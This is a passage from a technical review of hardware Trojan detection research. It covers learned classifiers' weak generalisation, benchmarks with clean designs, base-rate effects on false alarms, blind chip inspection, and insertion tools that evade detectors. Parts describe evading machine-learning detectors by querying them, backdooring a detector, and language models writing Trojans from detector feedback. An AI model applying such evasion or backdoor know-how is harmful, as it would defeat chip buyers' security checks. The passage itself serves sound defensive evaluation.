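| Random gates (pooled) | 0.914 | 0.978 | 0.946 | 0.976 | 0.286 | 0.778 |
| One netlist | 0.636 | 0.851 | 0.732 | 0.817 | 0.227 | 0.663 |
| One host family | 0.460 | 0.577 | 0.464 | 0.544 | 0.246 | 0.609 |

The F1 of both tree-based classifiers falls by about half between the pooled test and the family test. They miss more Trojan gates and raise more false alarms. The random forest's recall drops from 0.854 to 0.391, while its false-positive rate rises from 0.06% to 0.31%. Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because AP also falls, meaning many Trojan gates now rank below clean ones. Logistic regression has a low F1 in every test because it flags 6% to 10% of the clean gates.

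The choice of test set affects F1 more than the choice between the two tree-based methods does. In the pooled test, XGBoost's F1 is 0.032 higher than the random forest's. The random forest's F1 is 0.454 lower in the family test than in the pooled test.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to circuitry that files in the same family share. Four families have more than one netlist, and 46,626 of their 46,628 clean gates have the same name as a gate in another file of the same family. The training data for a classifier trained on one version of s38417 therefore already includes almost every clean gate of the next version, correctly labeled. The researchers acknowledge that matching names don't prove the gates have identical surroundings, but a small Trojan leaves most of its host circuit unchanged.

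Shared host circuitry may not explain the whole drop. In the pooled test, about nine-tenths of each Trojan's gates are also in the training set, so the classifier only has to recognise the remaining tenth. A defender never has most of the Trojan to train on. The family test also removes the other Trojans inserted in the same host, which may resemble one another. It leaves less training data too, since holding back s35932 removes a third of all the gates. Training on the clean version of the test host, without its infected versions, would show how much of the drop comes from the host circuitry alone.

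The average also hides large differences between families. The three classifiers found 92% to 100% of the Trojan gates in s15850 when Xiao and colleagues held back that family, but 11% to 20% when they held back s38584. For RS232, the random forest found 7%, XGBoost 29% and logistic regression 63%. Because s15850 has only one netlist, its netlist test and family test are identical. The drop between those two tests therefore comes entirely from the other four families, where the random forest's F1 fell by 0.22 on average.

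### Which clues the classifiers used

Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with some features removed. With only the 13 features that describe a gate's place in the circuit, the random forest scored 0.920, 0.736 and 0.544 in the three tests, slightly better than with all 36. With only the seven activity features, it scored 0.215, 0.128 and 0.064. MERO and the Trust-Hub builders' search for hiding places are both based on the idea that Trojans sit on wires that rarely change, but in this experiment rarity alone was almost useless for telling Trojan gates from clean ones. One reason may be that the simulation observed each wire only 65,536 times. A wire that carries a 1 once in a billion cycles then looks the same as one that never does, and clean circuits also contain many wires that rarely change.

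The researchers also found that all 30 half-adders (gates that add two bits) in the 16 netlists belong to the Trojan in one version of s38584. A classifier could learn from this that half-adders are malicious, though ordinary arithmetic circuits use them too. Removing the half-adder feature changed F1 by at most 0.016, so it doesn't explain the results, but a set with so few different Trojans may well contain other coincidences like this that nobody has looked for.

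Removing three netlists with questionable wiring had a much larger effect. The random forest's pooled F1 fell from 0.914 to 0.680, and its score in the family test fell from 0.460 to 0.358. XGBoost's pooled score fell only to 0.892. The scores still dropped from one test to the next in the same order, but the random forest's 0.23 drop in pooled F1 shows that a score can depend heavily on the choice of netlists as well as on the detector.

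The score dropped for all five families. If the choice of test made no difference, all five would move in the same direction one time in 16 by chance (p = 0.0625), which is the smallest value a two-sided sign test can give with five families. The five results also aren't independent, because each test trains on four of the same five families. All the netlists use one cell library, and the Trojans were fixed before training began. Xiao and colleagues make no claim about industrial chips, other libraries or attackers who adapt. They recommend that anyone who tests on several versions of one host publish the pooled score, the family score and all the individual family results.

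They add that a pooled score can be appropriate when a defender expects new Trojans in a known host. The netlist test seems closer to that situation, since the defender would have older versions of the circuit but no part of the new Trojan.

### Training on the suspect design itself

In 2021, Gaikwad and colleagues raised a similar objection to an earlier group of learned detectors. Each test of those detectors held back one netlist, but the training set still contained that netlist's ordinary wires with their correct labels, which a company would not have for a block bought from an unknown supplier.

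Their own detector, VIPR, trains on the purchased block it is checking, so it needs no trusted designs. The program first labels every wire in the block as clean, even though some may not be. It then inserts many artificial Trojans and labels their wires as Trojan. The few wires of a real Trojan are mislabeled during training, but the developers expect the artificial ones to outnumber them so heavily that the error has little effect. The trained classifier then checks the original block.

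A second program filters the results, dropping flagged wires that are not connected to other flagged wires, then fragments too shallow to be a circuit, and finally wires as easy to control as ordinary ones. Gaikwad and colleagues report that this removed up to 92.85% of the false alarms.

Xiao and colleagues' classifiers failed when they had to apply a rule learned on one host to another. VIPR avoids that problem, but it still has to apply a rule learned from artificial Trojans to the real one. If the attacker's Trojan looks unlike anything the insertion tool produces, the classifier's only example of it is labelled clean.

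### When the detector isn't told whether there is a Trojan

Almost every file in the usual test collections contains a Trojan, as did every design in the FANCI contest, but a buyer has to decide whether a design contains one at all. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game of hide-and-seek in which the number of hidden Trojans, k, may be zero (k ≥ 0, instead of the usual k ≥ 1) and the seeker doesn't know its value.

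The Seeker1 benchmark starts from eight circuits in the ISCAS '85 collection. The researchers inserted Trojans with their own tool, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They then ran both the infected and clean circuits through ABC, an open-source program that rewrites logic without changing what it computes. For example, ABC can turn a long chain of gates into a shorter, wider tree, or replace a group of gates with an equivalent smaller one. The researchers used 18 rewriting recipes and keep the details secret so that nobody can rebuild the benchmark and compare files.

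In a Trust-Hub netlist, the Trojan often stands out as a separate group of gates with revealing names. After ABC rewrites the circuit, the Trojan's gates are mixed with the host's. The clean files go through the same process, so an unusual structure is no longer evidence of tampering.

Researchers are supposed to send a judge a list of the circuits they believe are infected, and the judge returns only the numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts. The team proposes that research groups around the world each build such a benchmark, judge submissions once a month and publish the answers after three years. The rules would forbid working out the answers through repeated submissions. So far, Seeker1 contains only circuits without registers, which excludes any Trojan that counts or waits for a series of inputs.

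Sarihi and colleagues tested three detectors. Two, RL_HT_DETECT and DETERRENT, generate test inputs and compare the circuit's outputs with a golden model's. They never raise false alarms, because a clean circuit always matches the model. The rewriting doesn't affect them, because it leaves the circuit's function unchanged. The dilemma therefore only really arises for the third, HW2VEC, a graph neural network closely related to GNN4TJ.

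The researchers trained HW2VEC on 26 infected and 11 clean RTL designs, mostly from Trust-Hub. On a set with this ratio, a program that labeled every design infected would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 70% and an F1 of 0.83.

HW2VEC detected nearly 100% of the new Trojans before ABC rewrote the circuits and between 0% and 80% afterward, depending on the host and the recipe. The researchers then added 16 clean ISCAS '85 files to balance the training set, and the detection rate fell to between 0% and 20%.

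| Training set | Infected | Clean | Detected before rewriting | Detected after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Trust-Hub designs | 26 | 11 | nearly 100% | 0–80% |
| The same plus clean ISCAS '85 files | 26 | 27 | nearly 100% | 0–20% |

They attribute the fall to the changed balance of labels, which made the detector more likely to output "clean". Another cause may be that the detector had already seen the test circuits in clean form. Two clean versions of each of eight circuits would make 16 files, so the additions were probably the same eight hosts that the benchmark uses. If so, the detector learned to label these hosts clean and then did the same with their infected versions. Familiarity with the host inflated the scores in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, but here it would have lowered them.

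*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the same benchmark, also reports false-alarm rates for clean rewritten circuits. HW2VEC flagged 80% of the clean versions of c5315, 45% of those of c7552 and 40% of those of c6288, but under 20% for each of the other hosts. These three are among the four hosts in which it detected the most Trojans. Its detection rate never exceeded 80%, so it probably flagged c5315 about as often without a Trojan as with one, and it seems to have been recognising the host rather than the Trojan.

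The detector's results on two other sets of inserted Trojans show the same pattern. On the set that Cruz and colleagues made with TRIT, it detected 100% of the Trojans in c2670, 70% in c5315, and none in c3540 or c6288. On circuits from ATTRITION, the 2022 attack tool by Gohil and colleagues, it detected 90% in c7552 and 10% in c6288. Both sets contain only infected circuits, so they cannot measure false alarms, and the 100% would look like a success without the results on Seeker1's clean files.

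### A single score for misses and false alarms

Sarihi and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in a *confidence value*:

confidence value = (1 − FP) / (1/α + FN)

The score depends on the false-positive rate (FP), the share of Trojans missed (FN), and α, a user-chosen value for how much worse a missed Trojan is than a false alarm. With α = 10, a perfect detector scores 10, one that calls everything infected scores 0, and one that calls everything clean scores 0.91. RL_HT_DETECT averaged 5.55 and DETERRENT averaged 1.31, while HW2VEC averaged 3.33 with the smaller training set and 1.66 with the larger one.

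The paper shows the detection rates of the two test-based methods only in a chart, but the formula gives upper limits for them. With no false alarms, an average score of 5.55 means that RL_HT_DETECT found at most about 92% of the Trojans, and DETERRENT's 1.31 means that it found at most about 34%. The same group built RL_HT_DETECT and the tool that inserted the Trojans, so the comparison is not neutral.

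The two HW2VEC scores can't come from the rewritten circuits alone. A detector that finds at most 20% of the Trojans can't score more than 1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 1.11, even with no false alarms, yet the paper reports 1.66. The average must include the original circuits, where HW2VEC found nearly every Trojan, so it overstates how well HW2VEC handled the new benchmark.

### A contest with hidden files

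The ICCAD conference ran a contest in 2025, organised by the design-software company Cadence, that also mixed infected and clean files. Contestants developed their programs on 30 labelled netlists, and the organisers tested the programs on 60 hidden ones, 40 infected and 20 clean. A correct verdict earned two points, and locating the Trojan's gates in an infected netlist earned up to one more, measured by F1.

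Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026) report in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* that the top five teams averaged an F1 of 0.886 on the infected netlists but gave the right verdict on only 70% of the clean ones. The scoring partly explains this, because two-thirds of the files were infected, so a program that tended to flag files as infected was usually right.

Nader Tehrani and colleagues wrote LoRD, a program that uses nine hand-written rules for the contest's ten types of Trojan and does not learn from examples. For a Trojan that tampers with a program counter, for instance, the rule searches for a NOR gate that feeds exactly two OR gates and draws on a large group of comparisons. LoRD had an F1 of 0.957 and wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean netlists, which every contestant had also flagged. For comparison, they trained a language model of about 25 million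 parameters on the labelled files. It had an F1 of 0.254 and found 83% of the Trojan gates, but only 20% of the gates it flagged were Trojan.

Their result shows that a few rules can beat a learned model when the possible Trojans are known in advance. The hidden files contained the same ten types of Trojan as the public ones, eight of them from Trust-Hub, and Nader Tehrani and colleagues wrote the rules from the published code. Several rules also depend on wire names, such as the square brackets that mark the bits of a bus. The organisers had already revealed which hidden netlists were infected, though not with which Trojan. The contest gives little evidence of how LoRD, or the winning programs, would do on a type outside these ten.

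### Why most alarms would be false

The tests described so far contain a far higher share of infected designs than a buyer would expect to meet. Suppose that one design in 1,000 is infected, and that a detector finds 90% of infected designs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 designs, it would flag 90 of the 100 infected ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of those 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, would be real.

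In general, if p is the share of designs that are infected, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

About 98% of the same detector's alarms would be real on the set used to train HW2VEC, which has 26 infected and 11 clean designs.

An alarm from this detector still raises the chance that a design is infected from 0.1% to 1.8%. If a second test with the same error rates were run on only the flagged designs, an alarm from it would raise the chance to about 24%, and an alarm from a third would raise it to about 85%. The last two figures hold only if the tests make their mistakes independently, and two classifiers trained on the same Trust-Hub files would probably raise many of the same false alarms.

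The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate. Finding all the Trojans instead of 90% of them would raise the share of real alarms only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%. LoRD raised one false alarm on 20 clean netlists, a rate of 5%, and the top contest teams' rate was 30%.

A set of 20 clean designs is far too small to show that a detector meets such a standard. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 clean designs with no false alarms. That number would not be enough if many of the designs were versions of the same host, because the tests would not be independent.

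The rate of one in 1,000 is hypothetical. Nobody knows the true rate, because no malicious Trojan has been publicly confirmed. If the true rate is lower, the share of alarms that are real falls almost in proportion, to 0.18% at one in 10,000.

### Blind trials on manufactured chips

All of these tests used design files, but in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues ran a blind test on four real chips, made in processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. They assumed that the design was trustworthy and that someone had altered the chip in the factory or in transit.

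A red team emulated ten changes at random positions on each of four chips. It created differences between the chip and the layout file that the blue team received, without having altered chips manufactured. Some changes represented an added logic cell, and others a cell replaced with a different one. The blue team didn't know where the changes were. The chips have 3,410,580 cells in total, so the 40 changes affected about 0.001% of them.

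The blue team photographed each chip from the back with an electron microscope and used two programs to compare the images with the layout. One program looked for added cells by searching places where the layout has only nonfunctional filler for the metal contacts that a working cell needs. The other compared each cell with a reference image of the cell specified at that position in the layout.

| Process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real | Imaging time |
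|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 6.8% | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 62.5% | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 40% | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 1.9% | about 36 hours |

The blue team found every added cell on all four chips, but missed three of the six replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. (The results list four added and six replaced cells per chip, while the description of the red team's work reverses these numbers.) The researchers attribute the misses to image quality and think a better microscope or better software could reduce them. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms.

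The share of real alarms at 28 nanometres is almost the same as in the invented example, but the alarms would be easier to check. There are 367 places to check on a chip of nearly 1.5 million cells, and an analyst can look at each one again, or clean the sample and take a new picture, and compare it with the trusted layout. A netlist buyer has no such reference, and after a false alarm may have to work out what a strange piece of logic is for.

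The random positions make the test fair, but they may also make it easier than a real attack, because an attacker could deliberately choose Dorschel and colleagues' look-alike cells, the kind of replacement this method handles worst. The test may be harder in another respect, because the red team changed isolated cells. A working Trojan usually needs several, and an analyst who finds one will examine its surroundings.

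DARPA, the US military research agency, began blind testing of this kind much earlier, in its TRUST in Integrated Circuits programme. Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008) reported that the agency had awarded contracts to three companies for the first phase. A separate team made altered chips and software so that all the participants faced the same tests, and each year the targets required them to examine more transistors in less time.

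According to DARPA's *trusted integrated circuits* page, the programme would rely only on techniques whose performance can be measured, and would measure it by the probability of detection against the probability of false alarms. The base-rate calculation above needs those two numbers. The programme also counted any change to a circuit, whether or not it formed a working Trojan, much as Puschner and colleagues did later.

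DARPA doesn't appear to have published the participants' scores, so outsiders can't compare them with later academic results. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) reported that the university's Information Sciences Institute, which had provided services to TRUST, would produce the test chips for a successor programme called IRIS.

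## Random Trojans compared with Trojans chosen to evade the detector

In the blind trial on four real chips, the red team placed its changes at random. In 2022 Gohil and colleagues examined eight detectors, published between 2009 and 2021, that look for Trojans inserted by a foundry. They found that every developer had also picked the test Trojans' trigger nets at random from a list of rare nets. They argued that an attacker would instead choose nets that the defender is unlikely to activate together. In their view, the detectors' high scores on random Trojans gave chip designers a "false sense of security".

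A detector can do very well on random Trojans and still miss many that an attacker could choose. The MIPS processor in the experiments has 1,005 rare nets, which can form about 42 billion different four-net triggers. Test inputs from TARMAC, the method that targets groups of compatible rare nets, fired 99 of 100 random triggers in this processor. If the same share held for every combination, the inputs would miss about 420 million triggers, and an attacker needs only one. The true number is smaller because some combinations can never fire.

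Gohil and colleagues also describe the Trust-Hub Trojans as randomly inserted. That description fits many of the netlist benchmarks, but not RTL benchmarks such as BasicRSA-T100, whose trigger compares the circuit's input with a fixed value.

### How the search works

The program ATTRITION uses reinforcement learning to build triggers. It adds one rare net at a time and earns a reward if the nets in the finished set can all take their rare values at once but probably won't during testing. Over thousands of attempts, it learns which choices produce such triggers.

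It picks nets one at a time because their values depend on one another. If net H takes its rare value whenever net G does, adding H to a trigger that already uses G doesn't make the trigger harder to activate.

The program doesn't need the defender's test inputs. Before training, it samples groups of rare nets that can be active together and treats a combination that appears in none of the groups as hard to reach. Training took at most 12 hours per circuit, while a foundry has about three months to make a chip.

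Gohil and colleagues tested eight detectors on eight circuits with between 1,801 and 193,141 gates. Four of the detectors generate test inputs (MERO, GA+SAT, TGRL and TARMAC), and four look for changes in switching (MaxSense and three versions of MERS). For each circuit, the researchers compared 100 random Trojans with 100 chosen by ATTRITION. Every trigger had four nets, and they used a SAT solver to confirm that it could fire. They wrote seven of the detectors themselves because the developers' versions weren't public. For TGRL, they used the developers' test inputs, and they limited the other three test generators to the same number of inputs.

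### How far detection fell

The table gives the share of Trojans that escaped TARMAC, the strongest of the four test generators. The last column gives the share that escaped the inputs from all four combined with a set of random inputs.

| Circuit | Gates | Random Trojans that evaded TARMAC | Chosen Trojans that evaded TARMAC | Published ratio | Chosen Trojans that evaded all inputs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
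| c6288 (multiplier) | 2,416 | 0% | 41% | >41 | 10% |
| c7552 (adder and comparator) | 3,513 | 0% | 54% | >54 | 44% |
| s13207 | 1,801 | 1% | 71% | 71 | 69% |
| s15850 | 2,412 | 2% | 67% | 33.5 | 57% |
| MIPS (processor) | 23,511 | 1% | 88% | 88 | 54% |
| AES (encryption) | 161,161 | 48% | 99% | 2.06 | 99% |
| GPS (navigation module) | 193,141 | 62% | 95% | 1.53 | 95% |
| mor1kx (processor) | 158,265 | 1% | 87% | 87 | 87% |
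| **Average** | | **14.4%** | **75.3%** | **47.26** | **64.4%** |

TARMAC's average detection rate fell from about 86% on random Trojans to about 25% on chosen ones. The drop was smallest in GPS, at 33 percentage points, but TARMAC had already missed 62% of the random Trojans there. In the multiplier, c6288, it still found 59% of the chosen Trojans, and the combined inputs found 90%. Gohil and colleagues explain that many of the multiplier's rare nets can take their rare values at the same time, so a single input can activate many possible triggers.

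The other test generators did badly even on random Trojans. MERO's claimed activation rate was 93.5%, but in this experiment MERO activated only 20% of the random Trojans and 10% of the chosen ones. The cap on test inputs, the larger circuits and the rewritten code may all have contributed to the difference. GA+SAT activated 49% of the random Trojans and 12% of the chosen ones. TGRL's inputs matched the netlists of only two circuits, c6288 and c7552. It missed 21% of the random Trojans in each, and it missed 48% of the chosen ones in c6288 and 64% in c7552.

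Much of the gain over random insertion didn't require reinforcement learning. When the researchers proposed combinations and discarded any that could not fire or that appeared in the sampled groups, an average of 49.6% of the resulting Trojans evaded TARMAC. This method accounts for about 35 of the 61 percentage points between random and chosen Trojans. In c6288, 51% of its Trojans evaded TARMAC, compared with 41% for the learning program.

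The researchers generated factory test patterns with Synopsys TestMAX, a commercial program, and picked random Trojans that those patterns did not activate. Only 13.1% of these Trojans evaded TARMAC, so they did no better than ordinary random Trojans.

They also widened the triggers to as many as ten nets in the three largest circuits, and TARMAC then missed every chosen Trojan. A random ten-net trigger is also harder to fire than a four-net one, so the extra width explains part of this result.

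### Where "47 times" and "211 times" come from

The ATTRITION abstract reports an average success rate against TARMAC 47 times that of random Trojans. The researchers divided ATTRITION's evasion rate by the random rate for each of eight circuits and averaged the ratios. In c6288 and c7552 the random rate was zero, which makes the ratio undefined, so they evidently used 1% instead and marked the results with a "greater than" sign.

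The ratios are also unstable where only 1% or 2% of random Trojans escaped. In mor1kx, 1 of 100 random Trojans escaped, compared with 87 of 100 chosen to evade the detector, a ratio of 87. If the true escape rate for random Trojans were 4%, the ratio would be about 22, but a sample of 100 would still contain at most one escape about 9% of the time.

The ratio of the average evasion rates is 75.3 / 14.4, or about 5. This summarizes the result better because it means that about five times as many Trojans got past the detector, or 61 more out of every 100.

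The "211 times" figure is for MaxSense and compares sensitivity (the relative change in switching), where lower is better for the attacker. The researchers again averaged eight ratios, and one of them accounts for most of the average.

| Circuit | Sensitivity, random Trojans | Sensitivity, chosen Trojans | Ratio | Ratio in a power simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c6288 | 19.19% | 6.50% | 2.95 | 2.81 |
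| c7552 | 57.25% | 16.83% | 3.40 | 3.52 |
| s13207 | 49.30% | 10.27% | 4.79 | 4.66 |
| s15850 | 47.55% | 13.24% | 3.59 | 3.28 |
| MIPS | 2.12% | 2.48% | 0.85 | 3.55 |
| AES | 40.91% | 0.02% | 1,667.80 | 5.14 |
| GPS | 0.19% | 0.04% | 4.05 | about 1 |
| mor1kx | 1.19% | 2.79% | 0.42 | 13.53 |
| **Average** | **27.21%** | **6.52%** | **210.98** | **4.68** |

AES accounts for almost 99% of the sum used to calculate that average. The other seven ratios average 2.9, and in MIPS and mor1kx the chosen Trojans were easier to detect than the random ones.

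For the last column, the researchers ran a second experiment with an industrial power-analysis program instead of counting switches. The AES ratio fell from 1,668 to about 5, and the random Trojans in AES changed power consumption by only 0.18%. The two reversals disappeared. The power simulation is probably closer to what a tester would measure, and in it the chosen Trojans had an advantage of roughly four to five times. But it started from netlists, and Dupuis and colleagues had found that netlist simulations can differ greatly from layout simulations.

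Counting detections instead of averaging ratios gives a more modest result. Following earlier work, the researchers treated a Trojan as detected if its sensitivity exceeded 10%. By this rule, 45% of the random Trojans and 83% of the chosen ones evaded MaxSense. In MIPS, GPS and mor1kx, 97% to 100% of both kinds evaded it, so an attacker would gain little or nothing by choosing carefully.

### Trojans that other programs chose

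An automated search doesn't necessarily produce Trojans that are hard to find. Earlier in 2022, Amin Sarihi and three co-authors had published a reinforcement-learning program that inserts Trojans. They gave Gohil and colleagues the Trojans it had made in six small circuits. TARMAC missed an average of 0.03% of these Trojans and found every one with fewer than five trigger nets.

ATTRITION's Trojans evaded TARMAC 58% of the time in circuits of similar size. On c6288, the only circuit in both sets, Sarihi's Trojans evaded it 0.02% of the time and ATTRITION's 41%. This is probably because Sarihi's program was rewarded for triggers that involved more of the circuit's inputs, and the reward did not depend on any detector or estimate of detection. TARMAC's near-perfect score against this program is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker who tries to evade it.

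*Trojan Playground* (2023) describes a later version of Sarihi's program, which rewards triggers that use more rare nets. Each Trojan has five trigger nets. With randomly placed payloads, the program inserted 8,338 Trojans in nine ISCAS '85 circuits, but only 78 used five rare nets, and 88% used three. Using more rare nets didn't reliably hide a Trojan. In three circuits, the paper's own test generator found all the Trojans with five rare nets and missed some with fewer. This fits ATTRITION's approach, which focuses on how seldom the nets take their rare values at the same time.

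Whether a net counts as rare also depends on the circuit. The researchers labelled 5% of the nets in every circuit as rare. In c432, even the net that switched least took its rare value in 7% of random inputs, and 20,000 random inputs were enough to find 99% of the Trojans. Their detector found every Trojan in c6288 but about three-quarters of those in c3540. They suggest that Trojans are harder to activate in c3540 because control signals switch parts of it off.

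Changing how the Trojans were chosen had a large effect on DETERRENT, a test generator that Gohil's group had built. On the *Trojan Playground* circuits, it scored a confidence value of 1.24 with α = 10, equivalent to finding about 29% of the Trojans. HW2VEC, the graph neural network, scored 4.34 without false alarms, or about 87%. When the researchers added 19 clean circuits to HW2VEC's training set, its detection rate fell to 48%.

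In the follow-up *TrojanForge*, Sarihi, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) included a detector in the search. The insertion program received no reward for a working Trojan that the detector found and a large reward for one that escaped. They trained the program separately against five sets of test inputs, one random, one from DETERRENT and three from their own detectors. They then scored the first 100 Trojans from each run on the other sets.

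The results varied widely by circuit. After training against DETERRENT, more than 60% of the Trojans in c2670 and more than 90% of those in c7552 evaded the other tests. In c6288, fewer than 30% evaded all the test sets combined. In c5315, the program found no Trojan that DETERRENT's inputs would miss. It couldn't insert Trojans in c1355 and c1908, two error-correcting circuits whose rare nets depend on nearly the same inputs, so their rare values conflict. The longest run took almost six days.

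*TrojanForge* also found that DETERRENT's test inputs missed some Trojans even though their triggers fired, because a gate after the payload blocked the changed value. An attacker could deliberately place the payload where this happens.

DETERRENT's developers reported that eight test inputs covered every four-net trigger in c2670. When Sarihi and colleagues chose 20 candidate nets by their own method, DETERRENT's inputs activated only one of the possible five-net combinations, while one of the Sarihi group's test sets activated 173. Both results may be correct, because the two groups defined the possible triggers differently.

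### Disguising the circuit around the Trojan

Test generators detect Trojans through the circuit's behavior, so an attacker evades them by choosing a different trigger. A graph neural network detects them from how the gates are connected, so an attacker can evade it by keeping the Trojan and rearranging the gates. The Seeker1 benchmark did this with fixed recipes. *AttackGNN* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to choose the rearrangement by repeatedly querying the detector.

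At each step, the program chooses which types of gate a synthesis tool may use, and the tool rebuilds the circuit without changing its function. The program has access to the detector's output but not to its weights or training data.

AttackGNN targeted TrojanSAINT, a network that labels each gate as Trojan or clean. TrojanSAINT's developers had claimed that it correctly labels 98% of Trojan gates and 96% of clean ones. AttackGNN found at least one successful version of each of the 16 Trust-Hub netlists it tried. It needed only one step per circuit, choosing from ten gate selections, so an attacker could have tried all ten.

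An attack counted as successful if the average of the two rates fell below 50%, which can happen even when the detector finds the Trojan. A detector that found 90% of the Trojan gates but correctly cleared only 5% of the clean ones would average 47.5%. It would be useless to an engineer, but the Trojan would not have escaped it. The reported 100% success rate therefore shows that TrojanSAINT breaks down under rewriting, but not how often it would miss the Trojan.

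The Trojans themselves are also doubtful. Krieg had examined 15 of the 16 netlists and marked none as correct. The researchers added a demonstration with their own AES Trojan, which leaks the key after 2¹²⁸ encryptions, or about 10²² years at a billion encryptions per second.

They didn't attack GNN4TJ, the network that classifies each design as a whole, though their summary table lists a 100% success rate against it. When they ran its published model on 19 infected and 15 clean circuits, it labeled all 34 infected, including nine clean circuits from its own training set. A detector that flags every circuit can't be evaded, but a buyer couldn't use it to tell infected circuits from clean ones.

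### Does the attacker know too much?

Gohil and colleagues make fairly modest assumptions about the attacker, though a developer whose detector fails a test like these could reply that real attackers have less information. A foundry must have the layout to make the chip, and most of these detectors appear in published papers. The assumptions are that someone in the foundry can recover the netlist from the layout, knows what type of detector the defender uses, and has room on the chip for extra gates and wires. The attacker doesn't know the defender's test inputs, and ATTRITION doesn't use them.

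Two other choices favour the attacker more. ATTRITION samples as many groups of rare nets as the defender has test inputs. A defender with ten times as many inputs would reach combinations that ATTRITION never considered, and Gohil and colleagues don't report how the evasion rate would change. ATTRITION's sampling also resembles the way TARMAC builds its tests, which may have given it an advantage against that detector.

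Trojans from ATTRITION may also be hard to fit into a chip's layout. Each needs only about six to ten gates, but its four trigger nets may be far apart. The researchers demonstrated two Trojans in mor1kx, one that gives a user program supervisor rights and one that freezes the processor. Both connect nets in the control unit, the system bus and the part that fetches instructions. Long wires between these nets could slow the chip or not fit. The researchers suggest generating many Trojans because some won't fit, but the evasion rates include Trojans that nobody tried to place in a layout.

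A short program triggers each of the two mor1kx Trojans, so they work in normal operation and not only when a tester sets the registers through scan chains. This answers an objection about realism for these two, but the researchers don't show the same for the other chosen Trojans.

AttackGNN and *TrojanForge* require more from the attacker. AttackGNN must query the detector many times, which is easy if the model is public but hard if a company keeps it in-house. *TrojanForge* needs test inputs, though it tries to show that training against one set helps against others. *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis* (Alrahis and Sinanoglu, 2023) describes a much stronger attacker, who plants a backdoor in the detector. Small changes to a circuit then hid Trojans every time. A company that trains its own model on trusted data is at little risk from that attack, but it could still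 face an attacker who merely guesses what the model looks for.

Random Trojans suit a first comparison between detectors because a researcher can generate as many as needed and the sampling doesn't favour one detector over another. However, tests with them can't measure how well a detector will work against an attacker who knows it exists. A score on Trojans chosen to evade the detector only sets a minimum for what an attacker can achieve, since a better search might find Trojans that evade it more often.

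### What defenders could change

More test inputs can recover some of the loss. In c3540, the detectors in *Trojan Playground* together found about 80% of the Trojans with 20,000 inputs. With 121,000 to 191,000 inputs each, the three detectors individually found 86%, 89% and 97%. These Trojans were not optimised to evade the detectors, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with ATTRITION's Trojans.

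Gohil and colleagues also propose rebuilding the circuit so that more of its rare nets can be active together, as they are in c6288, which would let each test input cover more triggers. They consider filling the layout so tightly that a Trojan has no room, but say that designers rarely use more than 70% of the space in processors because they need the rest for late fixes.

A learned detector can train on the Trojans that fooled it. R-HTDetector, published in 2022, trained on netlists that an earlier attack had disguised by swapping gates for equivalent ones. Gohil and colleagues, who wrote AttackGNN, doubt that such training will be enough, because attacks on other kinds of neural network have often still worked after retraining. They also note that most methods for spotting altered graphs look for a few added or deleted connections, whereas their program can rebuild the whole circuit. They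 didn't retrain TrojanSAINT on their circuits, so their results don't show how much retraining would help.

### Benchmarks tuned to today's detectors

Gohil's group criticised Trust-Hub for not changing as detectors improved. Any fixed set of chosen Trojans, including ATTRITION's, will have the same problem. A set built to defeat test generators may also fail to evade other methods. HW2VEC, which never runs the circuit, flagged most of ATTRITION's Trojans in c7552, though few of those in c6288. The researchers publish the insertion program so that others can generate new Trojans for each new detector. This works only if someone adapts and reruns the program, and that will often be the researchers whose detector is being tested.

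Attackers may also use Trojans that a benchmark set of added gates doesn't represent. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) hides the malicious behaviour inside standard cells, which existing assessment methods model poorly. In the blind trial of image inspection, the detection rate was lower at 28 nanometres. According to Dorschel and colleagues, the trial's data could not show how much of this was due to the way the red team inserted the changes, the image quality or the cell library. Their own study of look-alike cells suggests that the library is at least part of the reason.

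Work on evasion has continued. *NetDeTox* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with a language model to evade graph neural networks, and *TrojanGYM* (2026) has a language model write RTL Trojans using a detector's feedback. Defenders have published much less on evasion. The 2026 tests of feature-based classifiers and of the rule-based program LoRD used Trojans fixed in advance, and no detector from 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published score on both random Trojans and Trojans chosen to evade it.

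The closest result comes from Popryho and colleagues, who generated harmless Trojan-like structures in industrial-scale netlists and found that leading graph-learning models failed to detect them. Their program places the structures where nets are hard to control or observe, without using any detector's output. The models may have failed because the structures were well hidden, or because the designs were far larger than the models' training circuits.

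## Language models that write Trojans and language models that look for them

Programs such as ATTRITION mostly work on netlists and can need hours or days of training for each circuit. Since 2024, several research groups have instead used large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and computer code. A general-purpose model can add a Trojan to RTL code without further training. This could end the shortage of test cases if the Trojans work and aren't all alike. Researchers have also used language models to find Trojans in RTL code.

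### Four systems that generate Trojans

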